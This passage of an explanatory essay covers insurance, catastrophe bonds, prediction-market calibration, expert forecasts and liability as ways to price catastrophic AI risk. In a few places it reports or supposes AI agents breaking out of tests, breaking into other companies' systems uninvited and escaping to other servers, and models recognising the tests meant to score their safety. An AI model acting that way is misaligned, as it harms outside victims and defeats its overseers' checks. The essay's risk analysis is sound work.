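Trout gives more useful figures. From conversations with insurers in 2025, Trout expected that a few might sell a frontier developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover, at 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year. Much past $500 million, they would probably offer almost nothing. These were indications from conversations, not binding quotes, but they are consistent with the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly had. For a $300 million policy, the premiums would compare like this:

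- Catastrophic AI cover at 6% to 10%: $18 million to $30 million a year
- Typical cyber cover at 0.05% to 0.5%: $150,000 to $1.5 million a year

Insurers have enough money to offer well over $500 million of cover. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions, and Trout estimates that a company combining several policies could get at most about $20 billion of cover. Between $500 million and $20 billion, insurers hold back mainly because they don't understand the risk well enough. Better tests and incident data could therefore bring more cover in that range, but would help much less above $20 billion.

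American property and casualty insurers, which cover nearly everything except life and health, had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. That is only 2% to 4% of the combined limits on their policies, which by Trout's rough estimate total $30 trillion to $45 trillion. This is safe as long as fires, car crashes and lawsuits don't all happen together. The insurers also need that surplus for hurricanes, so they could commit only a small part of it to AI.

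### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers proposes that AI developers issue them to cover their own disasters. With invented figures, a three-year bond might work like this:

1. The developer sets up a separate company, which sells $400 million of bonds to hedge funds and other large investors.
2. That company keeps the $400 million in safe assets such as government debt.
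3. The developer pays the investors 12% a year, or $48 million, called the coupon. They also receive the interest on the safe assets.
4. If no disaster meets the bond's trigger, the investors get their $400 million back after three years. If one does, some or all of the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it.

Investors put up the money for a bond before anything goes wrong, so victims don't have to worry that an insurer will go bankrupt. Bond cover is expensive because each dollar of it needs a dollar from investors, whereas an insurer can use the same reserve to back many policies.

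The coupon would have a fixed part and a surcharge that depended on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score for each developer's safety practices. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research could supply the tests behind the score. If the safest developer paid 10% and the least safe 14%, the difference on $100 million of cover would be $4 million a year. Developers would also have to publish measures of their risk and submit to outside audits, or few investors would buy the bonds.

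AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want to be paid a multiple of that loss. Based on past catastrophe bonds, it chooses a multiple of four to six and adds the expected loss on top:

- Coupon: 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%
- Premiums from five large developers: 5 × $10 million = $50 million a year
- Cover: $50 million ÷ 14% to $50 million ÷ 10% = about $350 million to $500 million

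The first line may count the expected loss twice. In the catastrophe bond market, the multiple usually means the coupon divided by the expected loss. If the historical figures from the market tracker Artemis follow that definition, the coupon should be 8% to 12%, and $50 million a year would support about $420 million to $625 million of cover. The 2% expected loss matters more than this correction because it is a guess. If investors expected to lose 4% a year and wanted the same multiple, the coupon would double and the same premiums would buy half as much cover.

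### Would investors buy it?

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane has little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably also lower the price of AI shares, which many investors own in large amounts. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies account for about three-quarters of the return on the S&P 500 since ChatGPT's launch. A pension fund that bought the bond could therefore lose money on the bond and its AI shares at the same time.

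AI Frontiers suggests that investors protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but this could be expensive. Suppose an investor holds $10 million of the bonds and expects AI shares to fall 20% after a disaster. To make up for losing the full $10 million, the investor would have to bet against $50 million of shares. If there is no disaster and the shares rise 20%, the investor loses $10 million on the bet and earns only $1.2 million from a 12% coupon. A smaller bet would lose less if shares rose but would leave much of the loss on the bonds uncovered.

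Developers might also improve their index score without becoming safer, by preparing their models for the particular tests behind the index. Even without this preparation, the models might recognise the tests. Investors would find this hard to detect, because developers know far more about their models than investors do. Trout and colleagues conclude that somebody still has to do the expensive work of assessing the risk before a bond can be sold, so the bond market can't replace underwriters and auditors.

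The proposed $350 million to $500 million is also small. Divided among five developers, it comes to $70 million to $100 million each, less than the conventional insurance OpenAI reportedly already has. Even if one developer could use all of it, it would cover at most half of the $1 billion loss in the example contract. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would make it much more useful. AI Frontiers also argues that if the bonds failed to sell, this would suggest the risk was higher than people had assumed. But investors, like insurers, could refuse because they can't estimate the risk or because it would hit many of their investments at once.

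Catastrophe bonds that cover cyberattacks are the closest precedent for AI bonds. The insurer Beazley sold the first in January 2023, for $45 million. Late that year, Axis, Beazley, Swiss Re and Chubb sold about $415 million of them to a wider group of investors. The first AI bonds would have to raise about as much as that entire round, with far less data to support them. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.

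The insurers that sold the cyber bonds were protecting themselves against claims from many customers at once, and they could do little to cause a worldwide attack. An AI developer that sold similar bonds would be protecting itself against its own mistakes, so the bonds' investors would have more reason to worry that it might take less care.

### A mutual or a compulsory pool

Developers could instead insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Suppose five developers each pay in $60 million a year and promise up to $500 million more after a disaster. If nothing goes wrong for three years, the mutual could pay:

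- Money already collected: 5 × $60 million × 3 = $900 million
- Further payments from members: 5 × $500 million = $2.5 billion
- Total: $3.4 billion, or $2.9 billion if the developer that caused the disaster can't pay its share

This is far more than the bonds would raise, and the members would keep any money they didn't need. They also understand the technology better than an outside insurer does. Trout finds that mutuals have generally prevented losses better than other insurers, because members who share the cost of one another's accidents have a reason to watch one another.

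Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by American nuclear utilities, is the main model for this idea. It requires its members to join an industry body that inspects their plants. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), when one utility ignored that body's warnings, the body took them to the utility's board and the nuclear regulator, and two top executives were removed as a result.

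AI developers would find this harder. They compete for the same customers and engineers, whereas most nuclear utilities served separate regions and could share safety information without helping a competitor. NEIL also mainly covers damage to its members' plants, not harm to outsiders. Five members are also too few to spread the risk well. A disaster at one developer could reduce the value of all five just when the mutual asked them for money, and a flaw common to their models could cause several disasters at once.

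If developers didn't form a mutual, a government could make insurers cover the developers jointly. American regulators can set up a joint underwriting association, a pool in which each insurer takes a fixed share of the premiums and claims. If 20 insurers shared a $2 billion policy equally, each would risk $100 million, which many could afford. Trout expects a pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent accidents, but considers it a good second choice. However, a pool doesn't create new capital, so insurers might offer less cover elsewhere.

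### The three layers of nuclear insurance

The United States has combined private insurance, an industry fund and government support since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Utilities had been unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers had been unwilling to cover an accident of unknown size. Today the arrangement has three layers, with approximate amounts from Trout and colleagues:

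1. A pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all the country's reactors pay the next $13 billion. They pay only after an accident, and owe roughly $140 million for each reactor, including those that had nothing to do with it.
3. The government deals with anything above that. The law now caps the industry's liability and commits Congress to considering further help for victims, but it doesn't guarantee an amount.

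If AI developers had the same arrangement, they would divide losses like this:

| Total loss | Insurers | All developers together | Above both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $13 billion | $36.5 billion |

The insurers' share would be close to the limit Trout expects for private AI cover. The second layer would be much harder to copy. If five developers split $13 billion equally, each would owe $2.6 billion, nearly 20 times what a utility owes for one reactor. Google or Microsoft could pay that, but a smaller company might not.

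The Act also directs nearly all claims to the plant's operator, even if a supplier was at fault. This reduces accumulation, because otherwise the insurers of the operator, the builder and the parts makers would all need reserves for the same accident. Trout wants AI law to similarly make developers alone liable for catastrophes up to a cap, whether or not they were careless. The cap would have to be well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, or it would protect developers at the expense of victims.

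Trout and colleagues credit the Act with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market, and report that it has even made the government a little money. But the upper layers of coverage are untested. America's worst nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers only about $71 million. Despite decades of experience, insurers have hardly increased the amount they cover themselves since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

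### Terrorism cover after 2001

Governments can also step in after insurers have left a market. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, much as many policies now cover AI losses without mentioning them. The attacks cost the insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout. Many bank loans required terrorism cover, so construction projects stopped when their owners couldn't get it.

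Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and pay the first part of any large loss. The government pays most of the rest, up to an annual cap. This brought insurers back, but the government doesn't charge them in advance for its share. Trout and colleagues call the scheme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made people less careful.

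The terrorism scheme covers only acts by people who are trying to coerce the public or the government. It might cover an attack by terrorists using AI, but it would not cover a disaster that an AI agent caused on its own, for example after breaking out of a test.

Trout and colleagues fear that a large AI loss could make insurers withdraw, as they did after the 2001 attacks, and that businesses would then stop using AI agents. They suggest that a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars. That is possible, but the total would be at least 20 times the direct damage. They put the direct cost of lives and property in those attacks at about $56 billion in today's money and the total cost at $150 billion, less than three times as much. They argue that an AI disaster could have a larger effect because AI investment now drives much of America's economic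 growth, and a loss of confidence could cause a wider slump. A smaller withdrawal than in 2001 seems more likely, since insurers have already begun to exclude AI.

### Charging for a government guarantee

A government that promises to cover AI disasters for free encourages developers to take risks. But it may have to pay even without a promise, because it can hardly refuse to help victims or rescue an essential industry. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, therefore proposes that developers pay the government a fee each time they train a large model, based on the computing power used and how dangerous experts think such a model would be. Nuclear operators, by contrast, used to pay a fee based only on a plant's maximum power, so the fee gave them no reason to run the plant more safely.

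The difficulty is getting honest estimates, since the people who know most about the models work for the companies paying the fee. Trout would use a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

Score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

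Suppose 30% of experts say that a disaster is likely, but they had predicted that only 15% would say so. Answering "likely" then scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15) = 0.69. The other 70% say it is unlikely, compared with a predicted 85%, so their answer scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85) = −0.19. This gives experts a reason to report a danger they privately believe in, even if few others share that belief. In theory, answering honestly is an expert's best strategy if most of the others do so too.

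A developer might still gain more from a lower fee than from a high score. Trout would leave out each developer's own answers when setting its fee, make sure most of the experts were independent, and heavily fine anyone who colluded. Researchers have tested the method mostly in small studies with far less money at stake. Even so, a fee based on a rough estimate would probably be better than a free guarantee.

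### Losses that nobody could pay

Some disasters would be too large for any of these arrangements. In one scenario from Lloyd's, a major cyberattack costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The American share is $1.1 trillion, about as much as the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers. The federal government could borrow that much, and its guarantee would spread the loss more fairly. But the guarantee wouldn't reduce the loss, because taxpayers, including the people and businesses that the attack had harmed, would have to repay the debt.

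Money would also be of limited use while the damage continued. If an attack cut off electricity across several states for weeks, a hospital with a large insurance payment still couldn't buy power from a grid that wasn't working. Some losses, such as stolen military secrets, have no agreed price on which to base insurance. And if AI caused human extinction, as some experts fear it could, nobody would be left to pay or compensate. A government could still tax developers for creating that risk, but the tax would serve to discourage it rather than insure against it.

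## Turning prices and premiums into probabilities

To tax a developer for the risk of a catastrophe, a government needs to know roughly how likely the catastrophe is. Prediction market prices and insurance premiums both reflect an estimate of that probability, but they also reflect other factors, such as the cost of tying up money or the extra amount insurers charge when they are unsure of the risk. For rare AI incidents, the corrections for these factors can be larger than the probability itself.

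### Calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket

Traders have habitual biases, which show up when someone compares many old prices with what happened. A market is well calibrated if contracts that trade at 70 cents pay out 70% of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked this with 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le sorted the trades by subject, time left and size, and fitted a curve to each group:

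log odds of the event = a + b × log odds in the price

The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. If a is 0 and b is 1, the prices are accurate. If b is above 1, prices stay too close to 50 cents, so favourites are too cheap and long shots too expensive. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. These are some of the values of b on Kalshi:

| Subject | Under an hour left | Two days to a week | Over a month |
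|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

With a slope of 1.83 and an intercept of zero, a political contract at 70 cents implies a probability of about 83%. Political contracts had the largest bias on both Kalshi and Polymarket. Le suggests that committed traders on opposite sides may keep political prices near 50 cents, and that weather traders overreact to the latest forecast. On Kalshi, large political trades were less accurate than small ones, even though big traders are supposed to know more. This pattern wasn't reliable on Polymarket. Roughly half of the variation between groups was noise, because thousands of trades can depend on a single event.

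The study has no evidence about a contract at 2 cents, because Le left out trades below 5 cents and above 95, where a one-cent step changes the odds a great deal. It also had no category for AI incidents. If we put 2 cents into the formula anyway, again with *a* at zero, the slope for politics with over a month left would give 0.12%, and the slope for entertainment would give 2.3%. The answer would vary by a factor of almost 20, depending on which subject an AI disaster resembles.

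The long shots that Li and colleagues examined are closer to the example contract, but only 14 of them came true, while their prices implied about 21. With so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.1 times the price. A researcher would need about 2,600 unrelated contracts to have an 80% chance of telling whether 1-cent contracts pay out 1% of the time or only half as often, and there have been far fewer than that on AI disasters.

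### Two more corrections to a price

Without calibration data, a reader has to correct for the causes of bias one at a time. For an unlikely event, the most important cause is the cost of tying up money. Suppose the example contract trades at 2 cents with a year to run, and money earns 4% elsewhere. Selling isn't worthwhile even if the incident is impossible, and buying is worthwhile only if the probability is above 2.08%. A price of 2 cents is therefore consistent with any probability from zero to about 2.1%. If the exchange paid 3% interest on both sides' money, the range would narrow to between 1% and 2%.

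The price also depends on how much people would value the payout. A dollar is worth more to someone who has just lost a lot of money, so people will pay extra for a contract that pays after a disaster. If traders value a dollar after the incident k times as much as an ordinary dollar, the correction is:

true odds = odds in the price ÷ k

With k at 1.5, a price of 2 cents implies a probability of 1.3%. A $1 billion loss is too small to make most traders poorer, so k should be close to 1 for the example contract unless hospitals and banks do most of the buying. k could be much higher for a disaster that cost trillions.

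Applying all of these corrections together would count some effects twice. Le compared prices with outcomes, so the slopes already include the usual effect of capital costs and of traders' fear of losses. Where good calibration data exist, they are enough. They don't exist for the example contract, and an outsider can infer from a price of 2 cents at most that well-informed buyers, if there are any, don't think the chance is much above 2%.

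### From a premium to an expected loss

To read a premium, divide the rate on line by the multiple of expected loss that insurers usually charge. An insurer that pays out 60% of its premiums in claims charges about 1.7 times the expected loss, while investors in catastrophe bonds may want four times or more. A multiple of two to five seems a fair guess for a rare and poorly understood risk. The indications that Trout collected for a frontier developer's catastrophic cover, 6% to 10% of the limit, then imply:

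- Lowest expected loss: 6% ÷ 5 = 1.2% of the limit a year
- Highest expected loss: 10% ÷ 2 = 5% of the limit a year

On a $300 million policy, 1.2% to 5% of the limit is $3.6 million to $15 million a year. That percentage equals the annual probability of a claim only if every claim uses the full limit. If the average claim used a quarter of the limit, the probability would be 4.8% to 20%.

The expected loss sets a ceiling on the chance of a very large claim. A claim that exhausts the policy costs the insurer the whole limit, so if the chance of such a claim were above 5%, the expected loss would be above 5% of the limit. On these figures, the chance that one developer owes $300 million or more in a year is at most 5%, and the chance that it owes $1 billion or more must be lower still.

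This inference can fail for several reasons. Trout's figures are for cover that could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so part of the premium is for disasters unrelated to break-ins. Most ordinary policies exclude such harms, so their premiums include nothing for them. No premium includes anything for losses above the policy's limit. A liability policy also pays only what the developer legally owes. Because developers' contracts cap what most customers can recover, an incident could cause $1 billion in damage but lead to only a small payout.

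The margin for ignorance is the hardest part of a premium to remove. *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot*, by the large reinsurer Gen Re, explains the margin with two urns, an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 20 marbles, one of them amber, so anyone can work out a fair price for a bet on drawing amber. The other holds 20 marbles of unknown colours, so there is no probability to base a price on. Gen Re thinks much of the risk of extreme AI and cyber losses, such as the failure of a model that many systems depend on, is like the second urn.

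Insurers sometimes quote for such risks anyway. Suppose an insurer believes only that the expected loss is between 0.2% and 5% of the limit, and charges 8% to be safe. Dividing that premium by two to five gives 1.6% to 4%, but the insurer has no reason to think those figures more likely than 0.5%. Competition can instead make the estimate too low. Trout expects that insurers entering a new AI market would cut premiums to win customers and collect claims data, and these discounts would look like lower risk.

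### Loss distributions from filed prices

A set of premiums for different limits is more informative than one premium, because each extra layer of cover pays only if a loss gets that far. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, give an example from the rates that one insurer filed in California. For a retailer with $50 million in revenue and a $25,000 deductible, the prices work out like this:

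| Layer of cover | Premium for the layer | Premium as a share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | $4,016 | 0.80% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $948 | 0.19% |
| $1 million to $2 million | $655 | 0.066% |
| $2 million to $3 million | $561 | 0.056% |

If the insurer added nothing for costs or profit, the last column would show, for each layer, the chance that a loss reaches that far in a year, averaged across the layer. The insurer apparently thought a loss of $1 million to $2 million was less than a tenth as likely as its price for the first $500,000 might suggest.

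Woods and colleagues turned this idea into a general method and applied it to 6,828 prices from 26 insurers:

1. Choose a type of curve to describe how often losses of each size occur, with trial values for its parameters.
2. Calculate the average payout for every combination of limit and deductible that the insurer offers, and treat this as the predicted price.
3. Compare the predictions with the filed prices and measure the average percentage error.
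4. Adjust the parameters and repeat until the error stops shrinking.

They tried six types of curve. For the insurer with the most prices, the best curve missed those prices by 18.5% on average and the others by 37% to 41%, but no type was best for every insurer. They then combined the results into a single distribution, which gives the $50 million retailer a 2.3% chance each year of a cyber liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million, and an expected loss of $428,000.

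The 2.3% is more believable than the $428,000. The insurers' base premiums averaged $7,211, typically for a $1 million limit, so nearly all of the $428,000 must come from losses above $1 million. At least $100,000 of it must come from losses above $10 million, but several of the insurers offered no more than $5 million of cover. That part of the estimate therefore depends much more on the curve's shape than on prices. Woods and colleagues also count insurers' costs and profits as losses, which they acknowledge makes the estimates too high.

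The method would work for AI policies if someone could collect quotes for the same agent at several limits. Suppose $50 million of cover costs $1 million a year and $100 million costs $1.3 million. The extra $50 million of cover then costs $300,000, or 0.6%. If premiums are three times expected losses, the average chance of a loss in that range is about 0.2%. Brokers see such quotes, but the public mostly doesn't, because non-admitted insurers rarely have to file their rates.

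### The nuclear premiums

According to Trout, premiums were once a better guide to the risk of a rare disaster than the official estimate. The Rasmussen Report, a 1975 study for the American government, estimated that a nuclear reactor would suffer serious core damage about once in 20,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so a country with 100 reactors could expect such an accident about every 200 years.

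Insurers had very few accidents to learn from, but they inspected the nuclear plants and would have to pay if one failed. In 1981 Chernick and colleagues, who were designing a scheme for utilities to insure themselves, calculated that insurers' premiums implied an accident about once in 400 reactor-years, or every four years in a country with 100 reactors. A 1992 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined the accident record and found that the insurers' figure had been closer to the truth than the government's.

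This is encouraging, but "closer" is a low standard when two estimates differ by a factor of 50. In terms of ratios, the halfway point is about 1 in 2,800, so if the true rate had been 1 in 2,000, the insurers would have been closer and still have overstated the risk fivefold. Accidents are also too rare to separate the two estimates well. One core-damage accident in a total of 1,500 years of reactor operation would have a probability of about 9% under the insurers' estimate and 7% under the government's.

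The premiums may also have been closer for reasons that had little to do with insurers' knowledge. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two years before Chernick and colleagues published their study, so later premiums would reflect it. Insurers also tend to set premiums high when they are unsure. If the government's estimate was too optimistic, almost any cautious premium would have been closer.

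Insurers did less well in Trout's other examples. Before September 2001 they charged nothing extra for terrorism, so the same calculation would have put the risk at zero. Life insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19 because they already had models of epidemics. But insurers that covered businesses for lost income took heavy losses, because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and some of their exclusions failed in court. Trout concludes that insurers price risks competently once they have recognised them, but fail badly before then.

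Insurers have recognised since the summer of 2026 that AI agents can break into systems uninvited, but those covering AI have little of what nuclear insurers had: a technology that changed slowly, engineers who inspected every site, and a single pool that could recover a big loss over decades. If a premium implies far more risk than a developer's own safety report, the nuclear case is a good reason to take the premium seriously, but not to trust it to within a factor of ten.

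### What experts and crowds forecast

Forecasts from people who aren't selling anything provide a check on prices and premiums, although most of them concern different events over several years. To compare them, it helps to convert each into a yearly chance, assuming that the risk is the same every year:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − total chance)^(1 ÷ number of years)

The resolved question closest to the example contract was written by dschwarz and will_aldred and concerned an AI cyberattack on infrastructure costing over $1 billion. The 84 forecasters gave such an attack about a 1% chance over 19 months, or 0.6% a year. The question resolved No, which is almost no evidence that the forecast was accurate, since an event with a 10% chance would probably not have happened either.

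Forecasters are much more worried about AI malfunctions in general. In January 2025, 136 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance, or about 21% a year, to a malfunction that causes 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. The forecast was still 80% that November, before any of the 2026 break-ins. A smaller group gave 40% to a malfunction with ten times as many deaths or 200 times as much damage. The gap between the two forecasts would probably have been much wider if forecasters had been thinking mainly about money, so deaths seem to account for a large part of both.

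In July 2025, a Manifold market with similar thresholds, which also counts some deliberate attacks, put the chance of a qualifying incident at 34% by the end of 2026 and 45% by the end of 2027. The difference implies an 11% chance that the first such incident happens in 2027. The market had little trading, mostly in play money.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, just before the breach at Hugging Face, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel that includes AI experts, about 60 forecasters with excellent records ("superforecasters") and over a thousand members of the public. It asked them how likely an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage is by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The experts thought that if such an event does happen, there is a one-in-four chance it will come by 2031.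 Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives about 16% by then, or 3% a year. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. They rated only the risks they knew about, dividing their probabilities among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or damage to society on a similar scale. For cyberattacks and weapons that people develop or use with AI, the experts gave catastrophic harm by 2030 an average probability of 21%, or about 4.6% a year. That average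 fell to 12% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

These two surveys are hard to reconcile. Saeri and colleagues set a far higher bar, a million deaths rather than 50, yet their experts gave a higher probability of reaching it by an earlier date, and for only one kind of risk. One reason may be that they could count harms with no price, such as the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. The format may also matter, because people who have to divide 100% among five boxes tend to put something in each. Even with precautions, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as beliefs, not tested frequencies.

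### Events after which nobody could collect

Prices can't measure the probability of a disaster that destroys the financial system or kills nearly everyone. A dollar paid afterwards would be worth nothing, so a contract on such a disaster should trade near zero, however likely it is. Experts can still estimate the probability, but after the very worst events nobody could reward those who were accurate. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees a 1% chance by 2030 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, compared with 0.08% if progress is slow.

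The Bayesian Truth Serum, the survey method that Trout would use to set developers' fees for a government guarantee, scores experts against one another instead of against an outcome. Dražen Prelec published it in 2004. The full score has two parts:

Score = ln(x ÷ y) + w × [sum over all answers of: actual share × ln(own prediction ÷ actual share)]

Here x is the share of experts who gave the same answer, y is the geometric average of the shares that experts predicted for it, and w is the weight on predicting well. The first part rewards surprisingly common answers. The second scores the expert's prediction of how the others will answer, and is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. With w at 1, if 30% of experts say that a disaster is likely, an expert who predicted 25% loses 0.006 and one who predicted 10% loses 0.154.

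Honest answers score higher because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose an expert privately believes a disaster is likely and guesses that 35% of colleagues agree. The expert expects colleagues who disagree to predict a smaller share, which lowers the average prediction to 25%. Answering "likely" should then score about ln(0.35 ÷ 0.25) = 0.34, and answering "unlikely" about ln(0.65 ÷ 0.75) = −0.14.

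This argument requires a large group in which most people answer honestly. It also assumes that experts start from the same background beliefs, and that those who hold the same opinion draw the same conclusions about what everyone else thinks. The last two assumptions look doubtful because AI experts disagree so deeply. Someone who thinks a disaster is likely might expect almost nobody to agree, and the score would then give that person less reason to be honest.

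Trout would repeat the survey every year and ask about specific disasters caused by models trained with a given amount of computing power. Developers could reveal how dangerous they think their models are without revealing how the models work, whereas an inspection might expose trade secrets. Developers would also learn from the questions which risks to reduce.

A developer's incentive to lie could be large. Suppose a developer is one of 100 experts taking part, and its fee is their average estimate of the chance of a $100 billion loss, multiplied by that loss. A developer that believed the chance was 3% but answered zero would cut its own fee by $30 million. Trout suggests that the government leave each developer's answer out when calculating that developer's fee, so the answer would affect only its competitors' fees. Trout expects this to discourage developers from agreeing to understate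 the risk, but it could equally tempt them to exaggerate it.

Published forecasts cause another problem, because the method needs experts to predict their colleagues' answers from private knowledge. Trout would ban participants from surveying experts shortly beforehand, but anyone can already read the results from Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute, and Saeri and colleagues. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would extract what experts believe, whether or not they are right. In 1975, it might well have rewarded reactor engineers for honestly answering 1 in 20,000.

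### What each source implies for the example contract

The example contract covers a much narrower event than most of these forecasts. It requires an agent that breaks in without being told to, $1 billion of direct losses from a single failure, and public evidence by the end of 2028. The highest figures below come from questions that also count deaths, so a probability in the low single digits of a percent is more plausible than 20%. The table doesn't rule out 0.2%, and an insurer's premium would be 20 times higher at 4% than at 0.2%.

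| Source | Chance in one year | Why it would differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| An invented market price of 2 cents | 0% to 2.1% | Covers the exact event, but capital costs hide the probability and slow disclosure lowers the price |
| Premium indications from Trout | At most 5%, for a claim that exhausts one developer's policy | Cover only what one developer owes, for many kinds of catastrophe, and include an unknown margin for ignorance |
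| dschwarz and will_aldred | 0.6% | Asked about AI cyberattacks on infrastructure before 2025, when agents were much weaker |
| Metaculus | 21% | Counts 100 deaths as well as $1 billion of damage, from any kind of AI malfunction |
| Manifold | 11% | Counts deaths and some deliberate attacks, with little money at stake |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 3% | Requires $100 billion of damage but only 50 deaths |
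| Saeri and colleagues | 4.6% | Covers deliberate attacks and weapons, requires far greater harm, and averages opinions |
| Bayesian Truth Serum, as proposed by Trout | No survey yet | Could ask about the exact event, but would repeat any mistake that experts share |

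## Making the price change what AI developers do

Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance could not replace liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, because a developer that owes nothing for a disaster has nothing to insure. Even a law that forced developers to buy liability insurance would achieve little by itself, because an insurer that expected no successful lawsuits would charge almost nothing and have no reason to inspect developers. A prediction market has even less effect on developers. If the example contract rises from 2 cents to 4, some traders gain and others lose, but the developer's costs stay the same.

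American developers face some liability, but victims generally have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer left out a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this to a car crash, where the court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting but doesn't consider whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A court would likewise consider whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have trained the model. Victims of a break-in might have a stronger case, because leaving a way onto the internet from a supposedly sealed test looks like ordinary carelessness, but they would still need the developer's own records to prove it.

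### A $10 billion company and $100 billion of damage

Suppose courts hold a developer liable for everything. The company is worth $10 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model does $100 billion of damage. The company can't lose more than it has, so the average yearly cost looks very different to its owners:

- Expected damage: 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion
- Expected loss to the company: 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

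A precaution that halved the probability would prevent $500 million of damage a year on average but save the company only $50 million, so the company would skip it if it cost $200 million a year. A precaution that limited the damage to $20 billion would prevent $800 million a year on average but save the company nothing, since $20 billion would still bankrupt it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay for all the damage it could cause, so the damage beyond what it can pay doesn't deter it.

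A small effect, which Trout takes from the economist T. Randolph Beard, works in the other direction. If a disaster bankrupts a company, it would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so safety costs slightly less than it appears to. With a 1% chance of disaster, the discount is one cent on the dollar.

Trout asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. On the figures available in 2025, the bill would probably have bankrupted smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived if their investors had put in more money instead of pulling out. Those figures are out of date, but losses in the largest cyber scenarios reach a trillion dollars or more, which few companies could pay.

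### When insurance reduces harm

Trout uses two questions to test whether insurance does more good than harm despite moral hazard. The first is whether companies were taking too little care before they had insurance. If they were already taking the right amount, an insurer has nothing to correct. The second is whether the insurer's inspections, discounts and conditions would add more care than the cover removes.

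Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer spends $20 million a year on isolating its tests, when $60 million would be best for everyone. After buying insurance, it feels safer and would cut this to $10 million if the insurer set no conditions. Insurance reduces the risk if the insurer's conditions raise spending to $35 million. If they raise it only to $15 million, the developer is less careful than it was without insurance, even though the conditions prevented a larger cut.

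Trout thinks frontier developers pass the first step easily. They are racing for a market that may have only a few winners. Each bears the full cost of its safety research, while competitors get much of the benefit by copying it. A disaster at one would damage the reputation of all, so each would prefer to leave prevention to the others. And the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, an effect known as the winner's curse.

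These problems are worst when the victims are not the developer's customers. Customers can leave a company whose product harms them, but Hugging Face did not have that option because it was not relying on the OpenAI models that broke into it. In December 2025, Trout published several examples of catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, including a model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The Hugging Face break-in seven months later was a much milder version of that example.

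Whether the price of insurance changes what AI developers do depends on who sells it. Trout finds that insurers prevent losses best when they specialise in one industry, belong to their policyholders, or have no competitors. An insurer with competitors may pay for safety research or teach a customer to run safer tests, then lose that customer to a cheaper rival the next year, whereas a monopoly keeps the customer and benefits from the lower losses.

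### Two ways to make cover compulsory

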